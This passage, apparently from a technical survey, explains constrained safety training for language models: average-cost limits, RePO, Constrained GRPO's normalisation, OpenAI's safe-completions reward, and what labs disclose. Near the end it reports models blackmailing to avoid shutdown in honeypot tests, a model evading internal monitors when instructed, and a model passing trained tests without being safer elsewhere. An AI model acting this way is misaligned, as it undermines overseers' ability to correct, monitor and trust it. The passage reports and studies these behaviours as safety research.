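The average cost satisfies a limit of 0, although one answer in ten is harmful. Unlike the cost in the robot tasks, this one can be negative, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one. If the safe answers became more cautious, with a cost of −2 each, the average would fall to −1.3 without any improvement in the harmful ones.

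The threshold in Certifiable Safe RLHF has a similar weakness. The method's costs cannot be negative, but with a threshold of 0.5, half the answers could have a cost of 1 if the rest had a cost of 0. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average, not for each answer. They argue that a limit on the worst possible answer would make training brittle.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". They trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with an average limit made it no safer. Their remedy, RePO, is to maximise

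E[R(x, y)] − λ·E[max(0, C(x, y))]

The max now applies to each answer before averaging. In the example above, the penalised quantity is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, whereas Certifiable Safe RLHF's formula with d = 0 gives max(0, −0.4) = 0.

At each update, RePO uses a cost model to sort the latest answers into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). It then raises λ in proportion to the average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum. λ never falls, but it affects only the unsafe answers.

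Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. They took safety percentages from Safe RLHF's cost model and, on a partly different set of prompts, from GPT-4. They measured helpfulness as the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
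| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, start | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

On Llama, Safe RLHF's average cost was well below 0, yet almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO cut that share by nearly two-thirds without making the model less helpful. A third method, SACPO, was less safe than RePO on both models but more helpful on Llama.

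RePO's theory starts from the condition that every answer is safe, but RePO did not achieve this in practice. GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of its answers unsafe on both models. The cost model rated the answers much safer, possibly because RePO had trained against it.

Other researchers have kept the separate cost model but changed the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its cost limit, and requires the constraint to hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs, an approach closer to the tail-risk criteria used for robots. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies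 the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer.

### When normalisation changes the weights

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for fine-tuning language models, has no critic to predict the return. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rates each one relative to the others:

rating = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

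Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this step can distort Lagrange multipliers. The obvious approach is to combine reward and cost into one score, λ_R·R − λ_C·C, and then normalise it. Dividing the combined score by its own standard deviation σ_S gives reward and cost the effective weights

λ_R·σ_R / σ_S and λ_C·σ_C / σ_S

where σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the reward and cost within the group. Whichever signal varies more gets more influence.

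Suppose σ_R is 2, σ_C is 0.3 and the two signals are uncorrelated. With both multipliers at 0.5, the effective weights are 0.99 for reward and 0.15 for cost. If the algorithm responds to violations by raising λ_C to 0.8 and lowering λ_R to 0.2, the effective weights become 0.86 and 0.51. Reward still has more influence than cost, although its multiplier is only a quarter as large. The effective weights also change from group to group when the multipliers are fixed.

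Constrained GRPO instead normalises the reward and each cost separately, then combines the results using the multipliers, so that the multipliers have their intended relative weights. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. For instance, a rare violation gets a large normalised cost. If one answer in a group of 16 has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0, the normalised cost of that answer is about 3.9.

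The researchers first tested the method in a simple 10 × 10 grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal and a fifth of the tiles were lava. The agent also had a battery that drained at every step, and it could stand still to recharge. Stepping on lava was one kind of violation and letting the battery fall below 10% was another, each with a limit of 0.01. The researchers trained each version five times for 512,000 episodes.

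With separate normalisation, learning was more consistent between runs, and both violation rates rose towards their limits as the multipliers adapted. When the algorithm mixed the signals before normalising them, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and noisier than the multipliers, and after about 150,000 steps the goal and the lava swapped order of importance.

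Girgis and colleagues count the near-zero rates as a failure because the agent did not use its permitted cost. That is fair if the limit represents a real budget, but a designer who wanted the agent to avoid lava altogether would prefer the version with near-zero rates. The experiment shows that separate normalisation makes the multipliers easier to control, but not that it makes an agent safer.

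In a driving benchmark, the results favour separate normalisation more clearly. A model that processes images and text had to stay in the drivable area in 99% of scenes. On the ordinary scenes, it managed 92.8% with separate normalisation and 88.7% with mixed signals, so both versions missed the target. A Lagrangian version of PPO, which uses a critic, stayed in the drivable area less often than Constrained GRPO with separate normalisation (89.1% of scenes), but avoided at-fault collisions more often (98.6%, compared with 95.7%).

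The method also worked on a language task unrelated to safety. Models had to give short solutions to school mathematics problems, with limits on how often they could be wrong or use an invalid format. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly when the algorithm normalised the signals separately, compared with 73.1% when it mixed them before normalising.

### What the laboratories disclose

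OpenAI used a method called safe-completions in GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe its reward as a product:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer that severely violates OpenAI's policy has an s of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. An answer can also score well on h by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

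Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following safety constraints, but their formula is less strict for minor violations. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8 earns 0.8, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.7. The method also sets no limit on how often violations may occur, so it is unconstrained. Like CaT, it multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the violation grows. Because the helpfulness score h is never negative, a violation cannot raise the reward.

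The driving study by Girgis and colleagues shows a risk of multiplying a reward by safety factors. Its reward fell to zero at any serious violation, and training on it produced a worse driver than using no reinforcement learning at all. But those safety factors were either 0 or 1, whereas OpenAI's score gives partial credit for borderline answers, which should give the model more to learn from.

OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned from the product reward. On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, the model trained with the product reward was safer on requests that could have either harmless or harmful purposes, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its violations were also less severe and its answers more helpful. The study did not include a method with a cost limit.

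*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes several stages of safety training for the model Claude. Claude first learns from stories about well-behaved AI systems and from documents about its "constitution", Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. It then learns from example conversations and through reinforcement learning in varied simulated situations. The paper describes no cost limit or Lagrange multiplier at any stage.

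"Honeypots" test a model's behaviour in fictional situations that tempt it to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one experiment, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on the honeypots and better on a broader alignment assessment.

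A model can meet a cost limit on the test it trained on without becoming safer elsewhere. After training on artificial honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, so it would have met a strict limit if the cost had been measured on those honeypots. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, also gives no cost limit. Its safety claims rest on attempts to break the model's safeguards, alignment tests and comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This improvement does not establish that the remaining rate is acceptable. OpenAI also monitors Astra when it uses tools, but found that the model could sometimes evade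 OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to.

OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before using it internally. This requirement resembles a limit applied after training. In an account of Astra's development, OpenAI also says it paused some training for two weeks after a security incident and strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds".

The companies publicly base their case for safety on tests of the finished model and on safeguards around it, not on a cost limit. They may still use a cost limit, since they do not publish every detail of their training.

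Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as one model in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It is therefore important to know which form was tested, because a test of Fable measures the model and its safeguards together, as a test of a filtered robot measures the policy and its filter.

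Instructions can have a similar effect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest models responded less well than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the models receive in the claude.ai app. The same models may behave less safely in other products that don't include those instructions.
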